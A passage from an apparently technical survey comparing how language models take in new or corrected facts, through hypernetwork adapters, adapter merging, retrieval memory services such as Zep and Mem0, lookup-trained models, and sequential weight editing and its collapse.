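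Doc-to-LoRA also did better than ordinary context distillation, the slower procedure it imitates. On 100 SQuAD examples, distillation with 100 generated questions took more than ten minutes per passage and reached 65% of the score the model gets with the passage in its prompt, while Doc-to-LoRA reached 87% in under a tenth of a second. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation would do better than Doc-to-LoRA if it used hundreds or thousands of questions, but it would take even longer. They also suspect that their hypernetwork has learned to treat every later question as being about the document, which would be a problem for an assistant that is also used for other things.

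Doc-to-LoRA computes each layer's adapter from vectors at that depth, so an early layer's adapter can't use information from later layers. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by appending 148 learned memory tokens to the document and collecting their vectors from every layer. A small transformer passes information among these vectors in both directions, and SHINE then rearranges the output into adapters for all the weight matrices in each layer. In the first phase of training, the model has to reproduce a text from its adapter alone, or complete a text when the hypernetwork has not seen its last 10–30%. Later training uses questions and answers.

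Liu and colleagues tested SHINE on Qwen3-8B, using web passages with 15 questions each. They measured F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer from 0 to 100. The model scored 23.2 without the passage and 69.4 with it in the prompt. SHINE's adapters, which took 0.3 seconds each, raised the score to 55.6. Fine-tuning an adapter of the same rank on each passage took 29 seconds and reached 33.0.

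Irrelevant text does more harm in an adapter than in a prompt. On SQuAD, SHINE scored 63.6 when it internalized only the right passage. When Liu and colleagues added other passages around it, bringing the average length to 2,000 tokens, the score fell to 37.5. With the same text in the prompt, the model's score fell only from 86.8 to 84.9. A model with the text in its prompt can use the question to find the relevant passage, whereas SHINE has to fit all the text into an adapter of fixed size before it receives the question, so the irrelevant passages take up space that the relevant one could use. The longer texts also exceeded the 1,150 tokens that SHINE's standard version was trained to handle.

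### Scaling up

Dhankhar and colleagues measured how results improve with size. They used hypernetworks of up to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion, and fitted their results with power laws of the form

loss = a·xᵇ

where x is the quantity that grows and the loss measures how badly the adapted model predicts the right answer. The exponent b was −0.226 for the size of the target model, −0.096 for the width of the hypernetwork (the length of its internal vectors) and −0.088 for its depth (the number of its layers). Doubling x multiplies the loss by 2ᵇ. Doubling the target model therefore cuts the loss by about 14.5%, compared with 6.4% for doubling the width and 5.9% for doubling the depth. They advise spending extra computation on a larger target model rather than on a larger hypernetwork.

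The target model's size probably matters less than it appears to in this experiment, for two reasons. The hypernetwork grew with the target, from 0.3 to 2.8 billion weights, because larger weight matrices need larger output layers. The facts also came from Wikidata, a public database, so larger models may already have stored more of them. Doubling the hypernetwork's width cut the loss on reworded questions about unfamiliar subjects by only 2.5%. The inputs were lists of four short facts, around 46 tokens in all, rather than documents.

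In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, about twenty times as many as any model for which a hypernetwork had previously internalized text. Training against such a large model takes a lot of computation, so they put around 90% of the hypernetwork into a trunk that different models can share. They trained the trunk on five models of 1 to 3 billion weights, then added new entry and exit layers for DeepSeek. In a trial with 64-token documents, hypernetworks with the shared trunk passed 90% accuracy, while one trained from scratch on DeepSeek was still below 75% after the same number of steps. The full transfer still took about three days on 64 high-end graphics processors.

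Devine and colleagues tested how well the model could reproduce documents of up to 4,096 tokens from the adapter alone. At each position, the model received the correct preceding text and predicted the next token. It was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the unmodified model, which can predict much of any text from the preceding words. At 8,192 tokens, twice the longest training length, the advantage had almost disappeared. At 16,384 tokens, accuracy fell to 22–25%, far below that of the unmodified model.

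They have not yet tested whether the model can answer questions about a document. The average could also hide the loss of what matters in Keller's letter, because a model could predict nearly every word of it and still miss "Lyon". Devine and colleagues note that names and numbers are often the hardest tokens to internalize, and they give extra weight in training to tokens that the model still gets wrong.

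### One adapter per document, or one for several

If the company has a thousand customer files, it can keep an adapter for each one. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) does this without a hypernetwork. For each document, a language model writes several versions of the text and a set of questions and answers, and training on these produces the adapter. When someone asks a question, the system searches for the relevant documents and loads their adapters instead of placing their text in the prompt. If it finds several documents, it merges their adapters into one, as *FCPRAG* (2026) explains.

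Adapters are small compared with a model but large compared with text. In Gemma-2-2B, the matrix that Doc-to-LoRA adapts has 2,304 rows and 9,216 columns, and the model has 26 layers. A rank-8 adapter therefore holds 8 × (2,304 + 9,216) × 26 ≈ 2.4 million numbers, or about 5 megabytes at two bytes each, while a one-page letter takes a few kilobytes. A thousand adapters take up about 5 gigabytes. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) raises this storage problem and proposes a small set of shared adapters, from which the system selects a combination. But with separate adapters, an operator can detach one customer's file without touching the others.

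Merging saves space and lets the model use several documents at once, but it loses information quickly. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, combined Doc-to-LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-2B and asked a question about each of the documents. When every question had the adapter of its own SQuAD passage, the model reached an F1 of 66.8. The merged adapters did much worse:

| Way of combining the adapters | F1 with 2 documents | F1 with 5 | F1 with 10 |
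|---|---|---|---|
| Joining, as for chunks | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 |
| Joining, then rescaling to the size of one adapter | 26.6 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Averaging, then compressing to rank 8 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |

Joining fails partly because the adapters resemble one another. Yang and colleagues treated each adapter as one long vector and measured the cosine of the angle between pairs. Adapters trained separately on different passages were almost perpendicular, with average cosines of at most 0.025, compared with 0.144 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.888 for SHINE. If ten vectors of equal length have an average cosine of c, their sum is √(10 + 90c) times as long as one of them, which is 3.2 times for perpendicular adapters, 4.8 for Doc-to-LoRA and 9.5 for SHINE. Joining five SHINE adapters reduced F1 to zero.

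The adapters may share a part that affects how the model answers in general, and joining the adapters repeats that part for each document. Two other systems try to keep the shared part separate. Internalizer computes a common block once and attaches it to every adapter. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) trains one adapter for the task and holds it fixed while training the document adapters. When answering a question, the system applies the task adapter once and adds together only the document-specific parts.

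Latent Merger combines the documents earlier. It averages the vectors that the hypernetwork computes for each document just before its output layers, then adds a correction from a small trained network. The output layers then produce a single rank-8 adapter. This gave the best scores in the table, and it worked even better with SHINE on Qwen3-8B. There, F1 was 56.8 with separate adapters and fell to 50.2, 39.8 and 30.2 when two, five and ten documents were merged.

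Even so, the Doc-to-LoRA result for ten documents is close to useless. Charakorn and colleagues found a word overlap of around 20% for Gemma-2-2B with no passage, so a merged score of 21.0 suggests little of the documents survived, although the two teams scored answers slightly differently. Yang and colleagues also didn't test documents that contradict each other. If the company merges Keller's letter from Lyon with an old file that places her in Basel, their experiments don't show which city the model would name.

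### When the document contradicts the model

A document that contradicts what the model learned in training has to compete with the old answer. Cheng and colleagues express this competition as two margins. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a score called a logit, and the token with the highest logit becomes the most probable. The pretrained margin is the lead that the old answer has without the adapter:

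pretrained margin = logit(old) − logit(new)

The adapter shifts both logits, and its margin is the amount by which it favours the new answer:

adapter margin = shift(new) − shift(old)

The document's answer overtakes the old one only if the adapter margin is larger than the pretrained margin.

Suppose the model gives "Basel" a logit of 6 and "Lyon" 4, so the pretrained margin is 2. The adapter raises "Lyon" by 2.5 and lowers "Basel" by 0.5, so the adapter's margin is 3 and "Lyon" wins by 6.5 to 5.5. Another document states that the capital of France has moved to Lyon. The model gives "Paris" a logit of 14 and "Lyon" 5, so the pretrained margin is 9, and an adapter that shifts the logits by the same amounts leaves "Paris" ahead by 13.5 to 7.5. The adapter would have to be more than three times as strong to change the answer, assuming the shifts grow in proportion to its strength.

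Cheng and colleagues argue that Doc-to-LoRA shifts weak and strong beliefs by similar amounts because its training documents rarely contradict the model, so the hypernetwork doesn't learn to make larger changes for firmly established facts. They tested this on 194 questions about documents with false or changed facts, sorted by the probability Gemma-2B assigned to the old answer beforehand. The adapted model gave the document's answer 68% of the time in the quarter with the weakest old beliefs and 16% of the time in the quarter with the strongest.

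The pattern on Mistral-7B was less regular. Accuracy was 55%, 59% and 58% in the three groups with weaker beliefs and fell to 19% in the strongest group, which contained only 16 questions. Cheng and colleagues also measured both margins directly on Gemma-2B and found that the larger one predicted the winner for all 194 questions. This adds little support, because the final difference between the two logits is by definition the adapter margin minus the pretrained margin. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because it does not follow from the definitions.

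If the adapter pushes in the right direction but too weakly, multiplying it by a constant should help. Cheng and colleagues select the quarter of layers in which the adapter is largest and multiply it there by 1.75. A second version first puts the question to the model without the adapter. If the model answers confidently, the system assumes a conflict and doubles the adapter in a third of the layers. Neither version requires further training. The table gives the share of correct answers on Gemma-2B, with conflicts graded from light (such as the host of a future Olympics) to deep (such as the chemical formula of water):

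| Adapter | New facts (%) | Light conflicts (%) | Medium conflicts (%) | Deep conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Boosted | 95.5 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Boosted after a conflict check | 97.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |

On Mistral-7B, the version with the conflict check raised accuracy on deep conflicts from 53.6% to 72.5%. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights needed a factor of 3 because its hypernetwork produced weaker adapters. On 40 questions about changed facts, boosted adapters for Mistral-7B did about as well as ROME, with 31 correct answers to ROME's 29. Producing an adapter took half a second, while a ROME edit took 45 to 60 seconds.

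The conflict check seems to do little. It looks for phrases such as "I don't know" in the model's first answer and treats almost every question as a conflict, so most of the extra gain probably comes from the stronger boost. Cheng and colleagues chose the boost factors on the same benchmark that produced the results in the table, but the gains held up on new questions with the same settings. On one set of 30 new questions, accuracy rose from 50% to 76.7%.

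Even with the boost, the adapter often fails to override the model's strongest beliefs. In the quarter of questions where accuracy had been 16%, the boost raised it to 47%. Several corrections in one document also interfere with each other. When Cheng and colleagues put three deep conflicts into a single text, the boosted adapter overrode 8 of 18 facts and the unchanged one overrode 3.

A stronger adapter can also worsen answers to unrelated questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell from 31.5% without an adapter to 20.2% with the boosted one. Cheng and colleagues restored it to 31.2% by switching the adapter off whenever the question and the document shared no significant word. This filter can miss relevant questions, for example when the question says "WHO" and the document says "World Health Organization". Adding a list of abbreviations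 fixed most such cases in a small test.

Boosting works just as well for a false document as for a true one, so Cheng and colleagues advise operators to authenticate the source before boosting. They also report that prompting can work better than boosting. On the 130 medium and deep conflicts, boosted adapters gave the document's answer 76.9% of the time. Gemma-2B gave it 99.2% of the time when the document was instead in its prompt, with a sentence telling it to trust the document over earlier knowledge.

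## How are facts stored and changed in retrieval memory?

Retrieval memory supplies a new fact as text in the model's prompt, which reduces competition from the model's old answer. The RAG systems described so far searched collections written by others, such as Wikipedia. An assistant that talks to customers also has to write its own records and decide what to do with the old ones when something changes.

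### From a message to a record

Zep is a commercial memory service for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service builds a record. Suppose Keller writes "I live in Basel" to the company's assistant on 10 January 2024.

Zep first saves the message unchanged, with its date. A language model reads it with the four messages before it and picks out the entities, here Keller and Basel. Zep converts each name into a vector of 1,024 numbers and searches its store for similar entities. The language model then decides whether this Anna Keller is already among them, and a mistake at this step can merge two customers into one. Next, the language model extracts the fact "Anna Keller lives in Basel". Zep stores it as a link between the two entities, with a vector for searching and a pointer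 to the original message.

On 15 March 2026, Keller writes "I moved to Lyon two weeks ago." Zep repeats these steps and works out from the date of the message that the new fact began on 1 March. A language model compares it with similar facts in the store to find contradictions. When it finds one, Zep keeps the old fact and gives it an end date, which is the start date of the new fact:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded on | Marked outdated on |
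|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller lives in Basel | 10 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2026 | 10 Jan 2024 | 15 Mar 2026 |
| Keller lives in Lyon | 1 Mar 2026 | – | 15 Mar 2026 | – |

The first two dates show when a fact was true, and the last two show when the system treated it as current. On 5 March 2026 Keller lived in Lyon, but the system still placed her in Basel because she hadn't yet written. If the company sent a parcel to Basel that day, someone checking the dates could see why.

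The *Facts* page of Zep's current documentation shows that the dates are estimates. Keller may have lived in Basel since childhood, but her message gave no start date, so Zep uses the date of the message. When facts conflict, Zep gives priority to the one it received last. If the company imports a letter from 2019 and stamps it with the day of the import, the system might record that Keller has moved back to Basel. Zep warns that the dates don't establish that a fact is true. If someone sent a prank message saying that Keller had moved to Oslo, that claim would get a start date too.

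### From the record to the prompt

When someone asks where Keller lives, Zep can compare the question's vector with those of the stored facts, look for matching words, and follow links from one entity to the next. It then ranks the results and adds the best ones to the prompt with their dates, for example "Anna Keller lives in Lyon (2026-03-01 – present)". The model then answers as in any RAG system.

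The Basel record is still in the store and resembles the question as closely as the Lyon record. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it searches. If both records reach the prompt, the model has to read the dates and choose correctly. According to Zep's current documentation, applications can use the dates to retrieve facts for a particular point in time, so an operator can exclude outdated records before the model sees them.

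### Replace the old record, or keep it?

Mem0, a competing service, used to let a language model edit the store directly. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a version in which the model extracts possible new facts from each exchange of messages. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar records, and the model chooses one of four operations:

- ADD creates a record if the store has nothing equivalent.
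- UPDATE adds detail to an existing record, such as the name of Keller's street.
- DELETE removes a record that the new information contradicts.
- NOOP changes nothing.

Keller's move would therefore mean deleting the Basel record and adding one for Lyon. The model makes this choice based on how it interprets the conversation, so if it misread "my sister has moved to Lyon" as being about Keller, it could delete a correct address. A second version of Mem0 stored facts as a graph and marked contradicted ones as invalid, much as Zep does.

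Mem0 has since redesigned its service so that extraction only adds facts. When a customer moves, the service now keeps both the old and new city, and its search has to rank the new one higher. According to Mem0, overwriting had sometimes erased key information, and deletion had removed facts that later mattered. The redesign raised Mem0's score on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, by 20 points to 91.6. But the company changed the search method at the same time, so it's unclear from the score how much the add-only extraction contributed.

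*Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) tested the editing step separately. Letting the system update records, or leave them alone when a fact was not new, made the stored memories less precise, probably because the model sometimes changed records incorrectly. The paper still describes these operations as worth using. A wrong update can destroy the only correct record, whereas a store that only adds facts keeps the correct record but may retrieve the wrong one. Giving an outdated record an end date avoids both problems, as long as the language model detects that the new fact contradicts the old one.

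### Why assistants keep user facts outside the weights

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, reports that deployed systems normally combine several stores, such as recent text in the prompt, a searchable database and an archive of vectors. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives several reasons for keeping records outside the model. A system can save a new fact without changing the model, revise one record at a time, and add storage without a larger model. Tracing a fact, giving it an expiry date or deleting it is much harder once training has distributed it across the weights. Outside records also suit a service with many customers, who usually share one set of weights but can each have a separate store.

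ChatGPT works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on saved memories, past chats, a user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI says ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. Saved memories are stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it. A newer version also keeps a summary of what it has gathered about the user and updates it as new chats come in. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* quotes OpenAI as saying that the background process behind these summaries helped make up for saved memories going out of date.

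If Keller had given ChatGPT her address, she could correct it in the summary or select "Don't mention this again". The second option is the retrieval counterpart of suppression, because ChatGPT refers to the address less often but the source stays in place. To remove the address, she would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first gave it, and every other copy in the summary, chats, files and connected apps.

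On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models, unless the user turns this off in settings. A fact that Keller first added to retrieval memory could then end up in a later model's weights.

### Failures between the record and the answer

The assistant answers correctly only if the system extracts the fact, the search finds it and the model uses it. If these steps succeed 95%, 90% and 99% of the time, about 15% of answers fail, since 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.85. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, by OpenAI's own figures. These figures don't show which steps fail in the remaining cases.

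Extraction can lose a fact before anyone searches for it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that summarizing old records can remove the exact name or date that a later task needs. For example, a summary might keep "Keller moved to France" but omit the city, Lyon.

The search can also miss a record that is in the store. Du points out that a user's message is often a poor search query. "Can you send it to my place?" contains neither "Lyon" nor "address", so some systems have a language model rewrite the message before searching. A record can become harder to find as the store grows. If the Lyon record ranks third today but twelfth after a year of new messages, a system that puts ten records in the prompt will no longer include it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

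An outdated record can also outrank the current one. Ding and colleagues give the example of a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because it matches the search more strongly. *MemOps* (2026), a benchmark for memory in long conversations, includes tests of whether a system still relies on an old value after the user has corrected it.

The model may answer from its weights even when the right record is in the prompt. Gemma-2B hardly ever did so when Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave it documents that contradicted well-established facts, but they also instructed it to trust the document, which made the task easier than it would be for most assistants.

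In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 360 million weights to copy facts from a database, then analysed its errors. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects, most errors came from retrieving the wrong fact. Fewer came from retrieving nothing, and the model rarely misused a correct fact. Together, the two experiments suggest that search is the weaker step. But neither shows how often a general-purpose assistant would answer "Basel" if its prompt contained a long conversation and records for both cities.

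If the search finds nothing, the model may fall back on an old address stored in its weights, and the user gets no sign that the search failed.

### Models trained to look facts up

Feldman and colleagues' model is a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM). Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, initially calling it "Large Memory". While an ordinary model learns to predict "Lyon" after "Anna Keller lives in", an LMLM learns to query a database and continue with the value it receives, so its weights should hold less information that could conflict with the database record.

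To prepare the training text, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents as database lookups. They used these examples to train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which then marked up a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. Each lookup has an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Anna Keller, city of residence) → Lyon. The lookups formed a database of 54.6 million facts and also remained in the training text where the model would need them.

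Training then predicts one token after another as usual, except that it ignores the returned values:

loss = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all positions t outside M

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and M is the set of positions that hold returned values. Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.01 at a position in M. In ordinary training, this would add −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the loss, and training would change the weights to make "Lyon" more probable. In an LMLM, this position adds nothing to the loss, but the model still learns to write the query and to use the returned value when predicting the words that follow.

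During use, the model writes a query, and the software finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text unless the similarity is below 0.6. This threshold involves the same compromise as the radius in GRACE, since a loose match might return Anna Kellner's city for a query about Keller. When Keller moves, an engineer changes "Basel" to "Lyon" in the database. If Keller's country is listed separately, the engineer has to change that entry too.

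Feldman and colleagues replaced the written query with a vector. When their model is about to state a fact, it outputs a marker, and the software searches the database with the model's internal vector at that marker. Training moves this vector closer to the vector for a question with the same answer, such as "Where does Anna Keller live?", and away from the vectors for other questions. The database can hold any short piece of text, so a fact no longer has to be written as an entity, a relation and a value.

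Both teams compared their models with ordinary ones of the same size trained on the same text. They also tested their own models with the database switched off. In the table, Zhao and colleagues' models have 382 million weights and Feldman and colleagues' have 360 million:

| Test | Ordinary model (%) | LMLM (%) | LMLM without its database (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported facts in biographies, Zhao and colleagues | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
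| Completing factual statements, Zhao and colleagues | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| PopQA, Feldman and colleagues | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA (difficult factual questions), Feldman and colleagues | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |

On five tests of general language understanding, Zhao and colleagues' LMLMs did about as well as ordinary models. But they are less useful without the database, and building an LMLM requires annotating the training text and training a new model from scratch. Written queries also add tokens to every lookup. Feldman and colleagues' vectors avoid most of this overhead, but their model doesn't always search when it should. Forcing it to look something up before answering improved scores by up to 9.3 points. The search also depends on vectors that the model produces, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the database after further training changes the model.

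LMLMs don't beat ordinary retrieval (RAG) on every task. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-2, with 355 million weights, the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each prompt. It completed 75.8% of factual statements correctly, compared with 58.7% for an LMLM of the same size. On biographies, the LMLM did better, scoring 23.9% against GPT-2's 20.1%. They expect RAG to suit long texts and questions that combine several facts, which their version of the LMLM doesn't cover. Neither team trained a model larger than 382 million weights, so it is unknown whether a model the size of a commercial assistant would keep its reasoning ability if trained this way.

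Some facts also remain in the weights. Without its database, Zhao and colleagues' model still completed 38.5% of the factual statements. Some of those completions may be guesses, since one example asks for the profession of an Indian man born in 1968, and the answer is "actor". But they acknowledge that the training doesn't keep every fact out of the weights, so the model might still hold some information about Keller after Keller's entry is deleted from the database.

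## Which approach answers better and damages less?

A company with thousands of customers has many addresses to change. If it edits the model's weights, each edit changes a matrix that earlier edits have already altered. After Meng and colleagues made 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model scored at chance level. Researchers have offered several explanations for this kind of collapse.

### Why repeated edits do harm

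Ren and colleagues compare the shift that an edit causes with the model's normal signal. They run n inputs through a layer, collect its output vectors and subtract their average. A singular value decomposition then finds a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. The singular value σ of a direction measures the total variation along it, so a typical vector has a component of size σ/√n there. If an edit shifts the output by c in that direction, the relative change is

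R = |c| / (σ/√n) = √n·|c| / σ

Suppose n = 10,000 and an edit shifts the output by c = 0.01 in two directions. In the first, σ = 500, so the normal signal is about 5 and the shift is negligible (R = 0.002). In the second, σ = 0.5, so the normal signal is about 0.005 and the shift is twice that (R = 2). Real layers have even weaker directions. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ ranges from 537.5 down to about 0.000007. If successive edits all shift the output the same way, R grows in proportion to their number, so after 1,000 edits R reaches 2 in the first direction too.

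Ren and colleagues tracked R through long sequences of edits. For ROME and MEMIT, reliability fell as the median R rose, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). For AlphaEdit, they found no significant relation between R and any of the four measures of an edit. Even the strong correlations are weak evidence of cause, because R and the damage both tend to grow with the number of edits.

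Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, look at the size of the edited matrix instead. For a ROME edit with C set to the identity matrix, they prove that

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

Here Wₙ is the matrix after n edits, and v_old and v_new are the layer's outputs for the edited key before and after the edit. In the earlier two-dimensional example, Keller's old output (0.6, 0.8) and her new one (1, 0) both have length 1, so the edit leaves ‖W‖² at 2. A target of (2, 0) would have raised it to 5. In practice, the search for v_new returns longer vectors as the matrix's norm grows, and these increase the norm further. The norm then rises roughly exponentially, as Liu and colleagues observed in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J.

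Their remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), rescales every target to the average length that targets had in the unedited model. Once the matrix has grown too large, v_old tends to be longer than v_new, so the next edit shrinks the matrix. With this one added line of code, MEMIT collapsed after 1,500 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, up from 400, and AlphaEdit lasted for more than 21,000, up from 4,000.

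A third account concerns the structure of the weights. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B into components, each mapping one input direction to one output direction with a strength given by its singular value. With only the strongest components, which made up 5% of the summed singular values, the model kept about 63% of its performance on general language tests. Random noise of a fixed size did serious harm when added to the strongest directions and almost none when added to the weakest.

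They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. By the last round, the dominant directions were almost perpendicular to the original ones, and the model had collapsed. Performance began to fall after round 10, but the dominant part of the matrix as a whole changed sharply only after about round 15, so the timing does not match exactly. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes the parts of each update that affect the dominant directions. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT's reliability was 83.5% with REVIVE, compared with 0.1% without it.

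The second and third accounts are compatible. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix had grown from 106 to 20,947, while with REVIVE it reached only 163. A matrix whose norm has grown about 200-fold consists almost entirely of accumulated updates, so its dominant directions are very unlikely to be the original ones. It is unclear which problem causes the other, because REVIVE also makes each update smaller.

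Ren and colleagues' account is harder to reconcile with these two because it places the risk in weak directions, where Zhang and colleagues found that noise does little harm. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, since one team decomposed a layer's outputs and the other its weights, and a direction can be weak in only one of them. But a shift of twice the normal signal in some direction may not matter if the model hardly uses that direction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that R doesn't measure a direction's importance, and they present their theory as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

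The norm account currently has the most direct support, because NAS postpones the collapse by changing only the length of the targets. But it doesn't explain all the damage. With NAS, Llama 3 8B did not collapse after 20,877 edits, yet its locality on CounterFact fell from 89.8% to 60.4%. An assistant in that state would still write fluently but would get many other customers' cities wrong.

### What the usual tests leave out

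Many editing papers report success rates close to 100% for single edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, attribute much of this to how researchers score answers. In a common procedure called teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step. If the target is "Lyon, France", a model that would have started with "Basel" still receives "Lyon," and gets credit for continuing with "France". The tester also cuts the answer to the target's length, so if the target is "Lyon", the answer "Lyon Lyon Lyon" counts as correct.

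Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and used each editor to correct answers that a model had got wrong. They then let the model write freely until it stopped and had another language model judge its answers. Six editors averaged 38.5% correct on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. ROME reached 58.5% and GRACE 1.2%.

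Cutting off the answer made the largest difference. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model could finish its answer. Some models repeated the correct answer endlessly, and others contradicted it. When asked on what date April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model correctly began with "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Adding an instruction to the prompt helped models stop, but ROME still scored only 55.6%.

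After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the six editors averaged 9.3% accuracy on the edited questions across three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Yang and colleagues describe this as the average without FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, but their table gives that figure only if FT-M is included. FT-M averaged 40.5% and the other five about 3%. But after FT-M edited Llama 3 8B, only 0.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions matched the original model's. GRACE left all of those answers unchanged, but the model got only about 2% of the edited questions right. In this test, no editor both taught the model the new facts and preserved the old ones.

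### Editing against retrieval

Ren and colleagues also let models write freely, and they added a retrieval system, SCR, to the comparison. The main tests used four models of 7 to 8 billion weights and sequences of 1, 10 and 100 edits as well as a full dataset, with further checks on models of 13 and 14 billion. SCR beat every editor that changes weights. The table shows results after sequential zsRE edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers:

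| Method | Reliability (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) | Portability (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.2 |

The locality column seems to count correct answers to unrelated questions, since the unedited model would otherwise score 100%. AlphaEdit roughly halved that score, and SCR left it unchanged. SCR's lead in portability matters just as much for Keller, because a model with "Lyon" in its prompt can infer that she lives in France. AlphaEdit did better on Llama 3.1 8B, with 69.5% reliability but still only 8.6% portability.

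Reasoning makes edits less dependable. Ren and colleagues found cases in which an edited model produced the right next token and then returned to the old fact as it reasoned. Most editing methods also harmed the model's reasoning. ROME lowered its score on mathematics problems by only 2.7 points after 10 edits, but accuracy was close to zero after 100. AlphaEdit hardly changed accuracy. One clear advantage of editing is speed. An edited model answers as fast as before, whereas retrieval adds a search and a longer prompt to every question.

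Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 question-answer pairs built from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They applied these in eight stages to five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, an editor that keeps changed copies of a weight matrix beside the original, avoided collapse, but its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model by 10,000 edits.

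With retrieval, the model answered nearly all the original questions, 78.6% of the rephrased ones and 66.2% of those rewritten in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. But the store contained the question-answer pairs that the test asked about, so finding the right one was easier than finding an address in a customer's letters. Accuracy on rephrased questions about older facts still fell as the store filled up. Accuracy on questions that combined two new facts barely improved, because the search found both facts in only about 10% of cases. Answering with retrieval also took up to twice as long.

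Ordinary fine-tuning of a rank-4 adapter also beat the specialized editors. It worked well for about 100,000 facts and then began to lose them. Thede and colleagues reduced this loss by blending the new adapter weights with the earlier ones after each stage, and the blended adapter continued to learn new facts through all eight stages. An operator who can't accept slower answers can therefore use an adapter, which is simpler than ROME or MEMIT but less accurate than retrieval.

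### Editors that survive long sequences

Some editors published since 2025 last far longer. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a step shared by two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, and calls it lifelong normalization. For each new fact, the editor computes a gradient, which indicates how a layer's output should change. It then subtracts the average of all gradients so far and divides by their standard deviation.

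Suppose three edits have gradients of 5.2, 4.8 and 5.1 in one direction, and earlier edits had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If we keep the average and standard deviation fixed for simplicity, the normalized values are 1, −1 and 0.5. The raw gradients add up to 15.1 and the normalized ones to 0.5. Normalization removes the part that all edits share, which would otherwise push the weights the same way every time. Early edits also help later ones by improving the estimate of the average. When Ma and colleagues skipped the first half of a sequence, the edits in the second half worked less well.

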